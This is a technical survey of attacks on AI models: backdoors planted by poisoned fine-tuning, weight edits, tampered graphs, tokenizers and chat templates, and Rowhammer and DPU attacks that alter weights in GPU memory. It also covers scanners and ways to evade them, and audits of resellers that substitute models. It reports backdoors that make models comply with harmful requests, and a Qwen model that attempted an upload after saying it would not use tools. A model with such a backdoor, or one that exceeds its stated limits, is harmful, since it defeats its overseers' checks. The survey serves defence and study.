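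A smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, needed fewer poisoned examples. In the team's trials, 15 out of 1,500 made the trigger work 75% to 98% of the time across three runs, while accuracy on clean requests stayed at 99% or more. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. eWeek's *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier* covers a study in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor a model with 600 million weights and another with 13 billion, although the larger one had trained on more than 20 times as much text. The documents in that study were part of the original training data, not used to alter a finished file. ProjectDiscovery considers its own results consistent with the study, and attributes the 125 examples its larger model needed to a harder task.

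Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, first trained an open-weight model to swap one JavaScript convention for another, even when its instructions ruled that out. She then built a backdoor using only ten poisoned examples, after which the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. According to Digital Trends, the work cost under $100 and took about an hour, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones. The article doesn't name the model or give benchmark scores, so it is better evidence that poisoning is cheap than that it is hard to notice.

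These experiments targeted models that write code or run commands, but the lender's model makes a decision. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) covers a closer case. Lelle poisoned an adapter for a classifier built on a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. The classifier checks incoming text for prompt injections, which are attempts to slip instructions to a model. A small fraction of poisoned examples made the backdoor reliable without reducing accuracy on clean text. Lelle trained the backdoor on a reference to one RFC, a numbered document of the kind that defines internet standards, but a reference to any RFC set it off.

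An attacker also has to get the trigger into a request. This is easy with loan applications because the attacker can submit one. A programmer's private requests are harder to reach, so *Poison with Style* uses the programmer's own code formatting as the trigger. The poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 95% of the time and lost little normal performance.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports a backdoor added to each of five open-weight models with one small adapter. The context of the request triggered the backdoor. The model detected that context from many small cues, so there was no single phrase to search for. The result was the same in every model the author validated.

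Some backdoors are triggered by something other than the wording of a request. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites earlier work in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor. A host that tests a model only before fine-tuning it for a customer could miss a backdoor of the second kind.

The attacker may not need to handle the model file. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) say in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model), can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine.

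There are reasons to doubt that such files would reach users. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a study that involved training a few hundred backdoored models, calls cheap fine-tuning attacks unrealistic and says a model poisoned so naively would be unlikely to enter production. That seems right for a large provider that trains and tests its own models, but it is less reassuring for a small host that downloads a popular fine-tune from a stranger. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone who sticks to the original release. This is true as long as somebody compares the hashes.

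### Editing a small part of the weights

Fine-tuning normally changes many of a model's weights, while direct editing changes a few that appear to control a particular fact or response. In PoisonGPT, an early demonstration from 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited the open-weight model GPT-J-6B so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edit had almost no effect on the model's score on a standard benchmark. The company uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under a publisher name one letter short of the real one, EleutherAI.

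Later work made such changes depend on a trigger. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites two methods, BadEdit and MEGen, that plant backdoors in small groups of weights inside the main network. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* uses a related approach to create BadSeek, a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with slight changes to its first layer. The article also plots the difference between a normal model and a backdoored one, but nothing in the plot indicates what the backdoor does.

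BadEngram, the attack that Fogel and colleagues developed themselves, uses a component found only in some recent models, a large table of learned values. The model looks up values in this table using short runs of words from the text. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, then sets how strongly each retrieved value affects the rest of the calculation. The table accounts for about 51 billion of the 176 billion weights in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in August 2026.

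The team retrained only the weights that connect the table to the main network, which number 32.8 million, or 0.019% of the model. The team wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, which it normally refuses, whenever a certain meaningless string appeared. It trained a separate copy of the model for each of two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested each copy on requests that copy had not seen in training.

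| Share of harmful requests the model complied with | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model complied with one HarmBench request and the original with two, so the altered model would have scored slightly better on a safety test. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench copy answered 84 correctly and the original 87, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

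Even with the trigger, the backdoor failed about half the time on HarmBench. That would hardly matter to an attacker who can try again, but it would matter to one who needs one particular decision to go their way. ProjectDiscovery's 50 out of 50 was for a single fixed command, while the HarmBench result was for useful answers to many different requests, so the two aren't fairly comparable.

Another experiment used a model with only 14.2 million weights to check how the attack works. The trigger succeeded 96.6% of the time in this model. Closing the memory gates over the trigger cut that rate to 0.32%, even though the trigger still reached the rest of the network. The backdoor therefore acted through the memory component.

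A provider may store memory tables apart from the main weights, on cheaper storage, and update them often. Fogel and colleagues argue that access controls there are likely to be looser. An intruder might then be able to change the memory without write access to anything else. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, however, the memory weights are in the same files as the main network. The team tampered with those files before the model was loaded. Checking every file against the publisher's signed record would catch this tampering.

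### Leaving the weights alone

A model also needs a computation graph, which is a list of operations specifying which numbers to multiply, add and pass on. Some file formats, such as ONNX, store this graph alongside the weights. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added a branch to the graphs of two small open-weight models, Phi-3 mini and Llama 3.2 3B. If the prompt contains a secret phrase, the branch shifts the model's internal values away from the pattern associated with refusing. Otherwise, it passes them on unchanged.

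The team found that pattern by comparing internal values on 100 harmless prompts and 100 harmful ones. Neither original model complied with any of the harmful AdvBench requests in the test. With the phrase, the altered Phi-3 complied with 62% of them and the altered Llama with 70%. Answers took about 5 milliseconds longer than the original 400, an increase of 1.2%, which a customer would not notice among ordinary internet delays.

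Schulz and colleagues judged normal answers by eye and found no difference. A benchmark should also show none, because without the phrase the altered model performs the same calculation as the original. A hash would catch the change only if it covered the graph, because the learned weights are unchanged. A host that uses the safetensors format gets the graph from its own software instead of the model file, so an attacker would have to alter that software.

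The tokenizer can be even easier to abuse. A model's output is a list of numbers, and the tokenizer file contains the table that turns each number into text. In HiddenLayer's *Tokenizer Tampering*, replacing one entry in that table changed an agent's actions without changing the weights.

*Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes three demonstrations that used the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4. One routed every web address the model wrote through an attacker's server. Another turned a request to list files into one that deleted a file of secrets. The most serious added a hidden command to every tool call, so the agent leaked credentials as it worked.

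The web-address and tool-call attacks altered the entry for punctuation that occurs in every web address or tool call, so they don't depend on a rare phrase. They don't have a success rate in the usual sense, because the software looks up the altered entry every time that punctuation comes up. A benchmark of multiple-choice questions might never use that entry.

Holmes adds that the change survives later fine-tuning, and that in May 2026 no public scanner checked for it. But the file is plain text, so anyone with the publisher's copy could compare the two and find the altered line in seconds, which is far easier than making sense of altered weights.

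Tampering can also alter the input text before it reaches the model. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* describes a change to the tokenizer's table so that "deny" reaches the model as "allow". If the lender instructed the model to deny anyone with a recent default, the model would follow the opposite instruction, while the lender's logs would show the correct wording. The attacker needs write access to the tokenizer file or to the folder where the software stores a copy.

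An attacker could also try to raise customers' costs. Trend Micro's *When Tokenizers Drift* warns that a tokenizer changed by sabotage or by mistake can double or triple the number of tokens in the same text. A customer firm could spot this kind of tampering itself, because the token count appears on the bill.

An attacker can also tamper with the chat template, which assembles the text that the model receives. Earlier in 2026, Fogel and colleagues planted backdoors in templates as hidden instructions. The model then follows instructions that neither the customer nor the provider wrote, even though its weights are unchanged from the publisher's release.

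### Searching for a backdoor with the file in hand

A host that holds the model file can check it for a backdoor before serving it. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token phrases (30,000³), and the trigger may not be a phrase. Scanners therefore look for side effects of the poisoning.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that relies on three traits of backdoored models. First, these models tend to leak their poisoned training examples, so the scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template and collects the output. It then picks out recurring pieces of text, tests each one as a possible trigger, and produces a ranked list of suspects. The tests use the second trait, which is that a real trigger tends to draw the model's attention (the mechanism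 that weighs the parts of the input) away from the rest of the prompt and make the output unusually predictable. Third, an approximate trigger often works too, much as any RFC reference set off Lelle's backdoor, which makes the search easier.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full. The tests covered clean and deliberately backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, and Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate. The largest model tested is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

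The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "approve". Insecure code is harder for it because such code can take many forms. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. The paper adds that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would remove one of the scanner's clues.

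Backdoors triggered by a topic are another difficulty. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested only the scanner's leakage step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one related to the backdoor.

A host that also has the original model and some clean fine-tunes of it can examine the changes in the weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical test that does this, which flagged every backdoored model it was tried on. BadSeek's author could not interpret a plot of the weight differences, but a suitable statistic can evidently detect a pattern that isn't visible in a plot.

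The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The test at first flagged two of six clean models, both trained with unusually small steps. After the weight changes were rescaled to a common size, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor in that run. But six is a very small sample. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of clean models would still flag none of six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶). The safety margin also varied by model family. Backdoored SmolLM2 models scored at least 2.2 times the alarm threshold, but the lowest-scoring backdoored Qwen model scored 1.34 times a threshold set by a single clean model.

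A less demanding approach searches for a trigger without examining the weights, by repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it as the next input. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six fine-tuned open-weight models and found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the same prompt was repeated. The loop gave two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. But neither method found a trigger in one of the six models, so a long search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a model is clean.

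The weight-comparison test needs clean models from the same family, which a host may not have. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted copy and does not know whether a backdoor exists. It provides about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods under those conditions.

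A backdoor's trigger is hard to find even when the bad behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028, from the behaviour they cause. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A provider can also monitor the model's internal computations while it runs and try to detect when a backdoor activates, without knowing the trigger. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a triggered input gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple detectors that scored above 0.99 on models built to contain a backdoor.

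In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), two standard detectors did little better than guessing in one test. A backdoor trained to hide its internal traces also made all the existing detectors in the comparison less effective. The paper's proposed method, which doesn't rely on those traces, still worked well.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms in service. Suppose it catches 99% of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered request it catches.

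Suspicions about a model can be hard to settle even when anyone can download it, as a recent incident shows. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage address at Alibaba Cloud, which belongs to the model's developer, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the connection, and many people wondered whether the model had a backdoor.

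Check Point, a security company, replayed that moment 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the upload destinations varied. This is some evidence against a backdoor, since one meant to deliver data to its owner would more likely use a fixed address. It doesn't rule one out, because the replays covered only one situation and a different one might trigger it.

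Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA recommends establishing where a file came from before testing what it does. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* quotes the reason: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." In the Qwen case, proof of origin could show that Cohere had the file Alibaba published, but not whether Alibaba's training had put a backdoor in it.

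## Experiments that alter weights in a running server's memory

Proof of where a model file came from does not cover the copy of the weights that a server loads into the memory of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large models. The server may use that copy for weeks without reopening the file. Restarting the server reloads the correct weights from the file, which undoes any tampering with the copy but also destroys most of the evidence.

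### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store each weight in 16 bits. One bit gives the sign, five give an exponent e, which sets the scale, and ten give a fraction f:

value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

The weight 0.5 has e = 14 and f = 0, because 2^(14 − 15) = 0.5. In binary, 14 is 01110. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. Most other flips change the weight far less.

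| Bit flipped in the weight 0.5 | New value |
| --- | --- |
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | about 0.5005 |

Every weight between −2 and 2 has 0 as its first exponent bit, and nearly all trained weights lie in that range. An attacker who wants to wreck a model therefore needs to flip that bit from 0 to 1, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536. Many language models use a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage because no flip can take a value outside −128 to 127, but the scaling factors stored with them are still exposed.

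In the lender's model, flipping the first exponent bit of 0.4 gives about 26,200. The lender would then approve almost anyone with any repayment record, and somebody would soon notice. Flipping the first fraction bit instead gives about 0.275, which lowers the applicant's score from 0.54 to 0.30 + 0.165 = 0.465. An attacker would want this kind of change because it is harder to notice, and it also takes only one flip. Finding the right bit is easy in the toy model because everyone can see what the second weight does. In a model with billions of weights, an attacker would need a copy of the model and a long search to find a bit with a similarly useful effect.

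### Flipping bits without touching them

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The next refresh doesn't repair the flip, because it restores whatever value the cell now holds. This effect is called Rowhammer, and researchers have studied it on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

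The attacking program reads only its own memory, so the usual limits on where a program can write don't stop it. Memory makers have added a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers get round it by also reading decoy rows.

In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto applied Rowhammer to the memory of separate graphics cards. They hammered four banks (blocks of memory rows) of an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. This took about 30 hours per bank and flipped eight bits in total. A bit flipped only after a neighbouring row had been read at least 12,300 times within one refresh period, about 23 milliseconds.

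The team tested four of the eight bit flips on five standard image models with 16-bit weights. Two of the four changed the first exponent bit of a weight, and one of these cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%. The test set has 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The other two flips changed fraction bits and hardly affected the accuracy of any model.

The figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, with the victim's memory shifted each time so that the flip hit a different weight. Eight attempts were enough for the average loss to exceed 99% of the original accuracy. The same attack failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the flips hit the first exponent bit of those weights.

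The attack also depended heavily on the set-up. Attacker and victim took turns on the same GPU, error correction was off, and the software that managed the memory gave freed space to the next program immediately. The attacker could therefore find a weak cell in its own memory and free that block so that the victim's weights would be stored there.

GPUHammer demonstrated sabotage that leaves a model guessing at random. Such a model is useless to a fraudster who wants one loan approved, and a customer firm would notice the failure within minutes.

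### From one flip to control of the machine

The team's next attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), targeted the GPU's page tables, which list the memory that each program may use. It flipped a bit in one of the attacking program's own entries so that the entry pointed to another page table. The program could then rewrite its own permissions and so read and write anything in the GPU's memory.

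After the one successful flip, the attacker can write exact values, which matters more for tampering than the number of flips. Replacing 0.4 with 0.3 is then no harder than replacing it with 26,200, and the attacker no longer needs to find a weak memory cell in the right place.

Lin and colleagues used the access to copy a language model's weights out of GPU memory. They also altered a single branch in the machine code of cuBLAS, the Nvidia library that does a model's matrix multiplications, and accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. This left the weights unchanged, so even a check of the copy in memory would not have detected the tampering.

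The attack then spread from the GPU to the host, the computer that the card sits in. Many hosts have an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the parts of the host's memory that a device can reach. The IOMMU was on during the test, but the attackers got past it by corrupting data in memory that the GPU is allowed to write to and that Nvidia's driver trusts. This gave them a root shell, meaning full control of the host, so they could change the model file, the system prompt or anything else on the server.

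In *GDDRHammer*, a separate group, Hu, Brown and colleagues, tested 25 graphics cards from two Nvidia generations and found much the same weakness in nearly all the RTX A6000s. The Toronto team's card was therefore not unusually bad. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that the group also gained read and write access to all of the host's memory, though with the IOMMU off, and later found that the cheaper RTX 3060 was vulnerable too.

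### How GPUThor defeated error correction

In 2025, Nvidia advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits alongside the data. The A6000 appears to keep one check byte for every 16 bytes. This lets the hardware correct one flipped bit in a group and detect two. Three flipped bits can cause it to "correct" the data to another wrong value without reporting an error.

Each bit flip in GPUHammer was the only one in its group, so ECC would have stopped the attack. But many operators leave ECC off, since it takes up about 6% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the team's tests. While working on GPUBreach, the researchers found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

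*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more intense form of hammering. Earlier attacks read the rows next to the target about as often as the decoys. GPUThor concentrates its reads on those rows and times the decoys to match the schedule of the memory's built-in defence. The team tested the old and new methods on four banks of each of four cards, for 24 hours per bank, with ECC off.

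| Card | Flips with the GPUHammer method | Flips with GPUThor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 |

The gain against ECC is larger than the table suggests, because the number of groups with two flips grows roughly with the square of the number of flips. The four banks of the A5000 contain about 16.8 million groups of 16 bytes. If 94,389 flips fell among them at random, about 265 groups would get two (94,389² ÷ (2 × 16.8 million)). For the older method's 658 flips, the expected number is about 0.01. Lin and colleagues counted 306 double flips on the A5000, close to the 265 expected by chance, and 81 on the other three cards together. They also found two triple flips, both on the A5000.

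Those counts come from the runs without ECC and indicate what ECC would have failed to correct. The team then turned ECC on and attacked the A6000 again, causing an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops every job on the card until somebody resets the card, and after nine errors in the same memory bank the card reports itself as defective. A hostile tenant could use this to put a shared GPU out of service.

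The researchers also got a root shell with ECC on. When the A6000 detects a double error, it takes about 10 milliseconds to shut down the running programs, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted page table during that time.

The GPUThor team could enable ECC on only one of the four cards it tested, the A6000 in its own lab. The other three were in cloud machines whose provider didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* incorrectly reported a root shell on all four with ECC enabled. The three cloud cards may well be just as vulnerable as the A6000, and the A5000 probably more so, but nobody has demonstrated it.

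The Next Web also warns that a triple flip could silently corrupt a model, leaving a wrong weight that nobody will find. This is possible, but it would be a poor way to tamper with a model because triple flips are rare (two among 94,389 flips, or about one in 47,000) and the attacker can't choose the resulting value. With ECC on, most of the other flips would have appeared in the card's count of corrected errors, so an operator who watched that count would have had thousands of warnings first. The page-table attack is the more serious danger to the weights because it is much faster. With ECC off, GPUThor took over the machine in 1.1 minutes, compared with 21.9 hours for the GPUHammer method.

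### Nvidia's advice, and the cards nobody has broken

Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the GPUThor paper came out. OSG (2026), a network of shared computing centres for researchers, summarised the guidance for its members: use ECC and the IOMMU together, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem. According to The Next Web, the GPUThor researchers also advise against sharing a physical GPU between customers who don't trust each other. They say a complete fix needs new hardware.

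Nvidia says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the route to the host. This seems to conflict with GPUBreach and GPUThor, which both worked with the IOMMU on, unless Nvidia means a stricter configuration. The IOMMU also doesn't protect the weights, because it protects the host's memory from the GPU, and the weights are in the GPU's own memory, where the attacking program is already running.

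The code for GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer is public. The Toronto team held back the GPUThor code when it published the paper and set 15 November 2026 as the release date.

All the confirmed cards use GDDR6 memory. Large data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks the memory chips. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100, or on an RTX 3080 laptop card, even though the laptop card uses GDDR6. The H100 and the RTX 5090 have error correction inside the memory chips, which Lin and colleagues think probably hides single flips. GPUThor also found no flips on HBM or the newer GDDR7, and Nvidia reports none on HBM2e, the A100's memory.

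These negative results are reassuring but provisional. A change of method raised the number of flips on the A6000 from eight to more than 57,000 in about a year. The Next Web cites a report that, according to the GPUThor paper, the takeover could still work on an A100, which has the same class of error correction, but nobody has yet produced the flips it would need on that card. Some data-centre cards also don't use HBM. OSG notes that its members have used the A10, a data-centre card with GDDR6, although Nvidia hasn't confirmed it as vulnerable.

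### Real flips and computed flips

Much of the research on bit flips in AI models simulates them in software, without disturbing a memory chip. Researchers edit a copy of the weights and measure how the answers change. GPUHammer based its plan on one of these simulations, *Terminal Brain Damage*, which found that a single flip could cut an image model's accuracy by up to 99% and that nearly half of the weights were vulnerable.

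Two simulated attacks, SBFA and TFL, apply the idea to language models. SBFA searches for a single bit flip that makes the whole model fail. TFL tries to change the answers to chosen prompts while leaving other answers mostly unchanged, which is closer to what a fraudster would want from the lender's model.

In real memory, an attacker can flip only the bits stored in weak cells, whereas a simulation can flip any bit. On the A5000, the most vulnerable card, GPUThor found about 377,000 flips per gigabyte, or one bit in every 23,000. An attacker who can influence where the victim's weights are stored may be able to line up a chosen weight with a weak cell, as GPUHammer did by trial and error. An attack that needs a dozen particular flips has to do this for each one, without other flips spoiling the model.

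The GPUBreach paper cites earlier work that used real bit flips, caused by Rowhammer on a GPU, to jailbreak language models, making them answer requests they would normally refuse. GPUBreach also makes the distinction between real and simulated flips less important. Once a program can write anywhere in GPU memory, it can make any set of changes that a simulation has found, wherever the weak cells are. No one in the Toronto series combined this kind of memory access with changes found by simulation, but each has worked separately.

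### Overwriting weights through a network processor

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium changed a model's weights through the server's data processing unit (DPU), without using disturbance to flip bits. The change altered the model's answers to questions about Taiwan and chest pain.

A DPU is a small computer that sits between a server and the network and takes over jobs such as encryption and traffic filtering. It can read and write the server's memory without going through the server's main processor. This helps move data quickly, but whoever controls the DPU may be able to overwrite what is in memory.

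The attacker must therefore control the DPU first. In the talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes one way to do this on Nvidia's BlueField-3. He bypassed secure boot, the check that a machine starts only approved software, and installed a bootkit, which is malicious software that loads before the operating system. From there he could attack the host's memory. To use this bypass, an attacker would first need some way to change the software the DPU starts from, such as an administrator's login, a compromised update or physical access to the machine.

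For someone who meets those conditions, this is a much better tool than Rowhammer. The attacker can write chosen values, which is how a model can go wrong on two topics while still working on the rest. ECC wouldn't help, because it detects data that has changed since it was written. When a device writes a new value, the memory stores new check bits to match. Security software on the host may not detect the attack, since the malicious program runs on a different computer. Reinstalling the host's operating system would leave that program in place.

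A correctly configured IOMMU could limit which parts of the host's memory the DPU can reach. How much that helps depends on which memory the DPU needs for its normal work.

### Who could do this in a large cloud

An attacker who rents a GPU from a large cloud would struggle to use Rowhammer against a leading closed model, because the attack requires running programs on the same physical GPU as the victim. The companies that serve these models spread each one over many chips, as Anthropic does, and have little reason to let outsiders run code on them. Many of these chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Laboratory tests have produced bit flips in HBM2 chips, but nobody has shown them in the HBM of a working GPU. Lin and colleagues add that two Nvidia features would have blocked GPUHammer's attack on another tenant: partitioning a GPU's memory, and reserving whole GPUs for one customer under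 what Nvidia calls confidential computing.

A small host that serves an open-weight model from rented workstation cards is a more plausible victim. It may share a GPU with other customers to save money, and its cloud provider may have left ECC off. The attacker can also download the same weights and work out in advance which ones to change. A firm that buys from such a host can't check these conditions through the API, but it can ask the host what kind of memory the cards have, whether ECC is on and whether other customers share the cards.

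A malicious software package or model file may bring hostile code onto even a GPU that has just one customer. GPUBreach could then turn limited access into control of the whole server. If the code is already running inside the program that serves the model, however, it can usually overwrite the weights directly, without Rowhammer.

Insiders, and intruders who have stolen an administrator's access, can also change the memory by ordinary means. They would want the DPU mainly to hide in, or to reach many servers at once if they could alter the software that a cloud company installs on all its DPUs. Only a few people at a large cloud company should have that kind of access, but customers cannot check how many do.

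All of these results come from researchers' tests. Sims noted in his report on GDDRHammer that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack in the wild. Someone who can steal a password, as the LiteLLM attackers did, has an easier way into most servers than Rowhammer.

A provider can check for altered weights by periodically computing checksums of the copy in memory and comparing them with those of the original file. This would catch a weight that had changed from 0.4 to 0.3, however the change was made, provided that the attacker didn't also control the checking program. It would miss GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS unless the check also covered the code in memory.

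## What has been observed in live AI services

Researchers have also tested AI services that paying customers use. They can do this only from outside, usually by sending the same questions to a reseller and to the official API and comparing the answers. These tests have repeatedly found services whose answers don't match those of the advertised model. Providers have disclosed faults that changed their own models' answers for weeks and, in one case, an unauthorised change by an employee. There is no evidence in any of these cases that an intruder altered the weights.

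### Seventeen resellers in 187 research papers

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, audited "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial resellers that offer leading models in places where the makers don't sell them. These resellers use their own accounts with the makers and don't document where they send requests.

To find shadow APIs, the team started with papers accepted in 2024 at two large AI conferences, ICLR and ACL. Of the 2,113 papers with published code, 92 used LLM APIs, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. The team identified these by looking for code that kept an official model name but replaced the official web address with a reseller's. They then searched GitHub for the same addresses, found more projects and resellers, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared.

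The team found 17 resellers used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. The papers' results may still be correct, but readers can't be sure which model produced them. Fifteen of the resellers were individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time the team wrote up its findings.

The team tested three of them, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. It chose these three because they were popular, open to the public and sold all the models it wanted to compare, so the results may not hold for the other 14.

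The largest gap involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. The model answered 83.82% correctly through the official API but averaged 36.95% through the three resellers, the worst of which scored 47.21 percentage points below the official API. On a legal test, the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers. One MedQA question concerned a patient in labour with major bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. The official API gave the right answer in all three runs, and all three resellers gave the same wrong answer every time.

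Elsewhere, the resellers differed more from one another. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through reseller A than through the official API, while reseller E averaged only 2.64 points below the official API across the mathematics and science tests.

Zhang and colleagues also used fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to set questions with those of known models. They tested each of eight models once at each of the three resellers. In 11 of the 24 tests (45.83%), the answers matched a different model from the one ordered. This share of tests can't be converted into a share of customers' calls.

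| Model ordered | Closest match | Reseller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | A |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
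| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |

Errors in the method can't explain most of these mismatches. In a controlled trial, the method wrongly flagged 3% of honest services. At that rate, 24 tests would produce fewer than one false alarm on average (24 × 0.03 ≈ 0.7).

The table is weaker evidence of fraud than its total of 11 mismatches suggests, because in four of them (the last three rows) the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one ordered. A reseller saves nothing by answering GPT-5-mini requests with GPT-5. Those four could be routing mistakes or fingerprinting errors, although reseller A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could easily have afforded to supply the newer version.

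Fingerprinting may also have misidentified the substitute. The "GPT-5" that matched GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on the mathematics competition, which is hard to believe for such a small model. Fingerprinting only finds the closest match on a list of known models, and the true substitute may not have been on that list.

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, which makes its losses on MedQA harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning turned off or cut back to save money. The three losses were within one point of each other, so a common cause seems likely. That cause could be a shared default setting rather than a decision by each reseller, since 11 of the 17 services run on the same open-source reselling program or a derivative of it. A firm that checked only the model's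 identity would have missed the worst failure in the audit.

### Ten gateways and twenty relays

Lin, Wan and colleagues, a different team from the Rowhammer researchers, tested 10 commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (ACM Internet Measurement Conference, 2026). They collected answers from the official APIs of 24 models and trained a classifier to recognise each model from features such as whether its answer was correct and how many reasoning steps it took. They then asked each model on each gateway 55 questions, five times each, and measured how often the classifier recognised the model they had requested.

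| Model ordered | Official API | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 54.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.1% | 58.2% | 97.1% |

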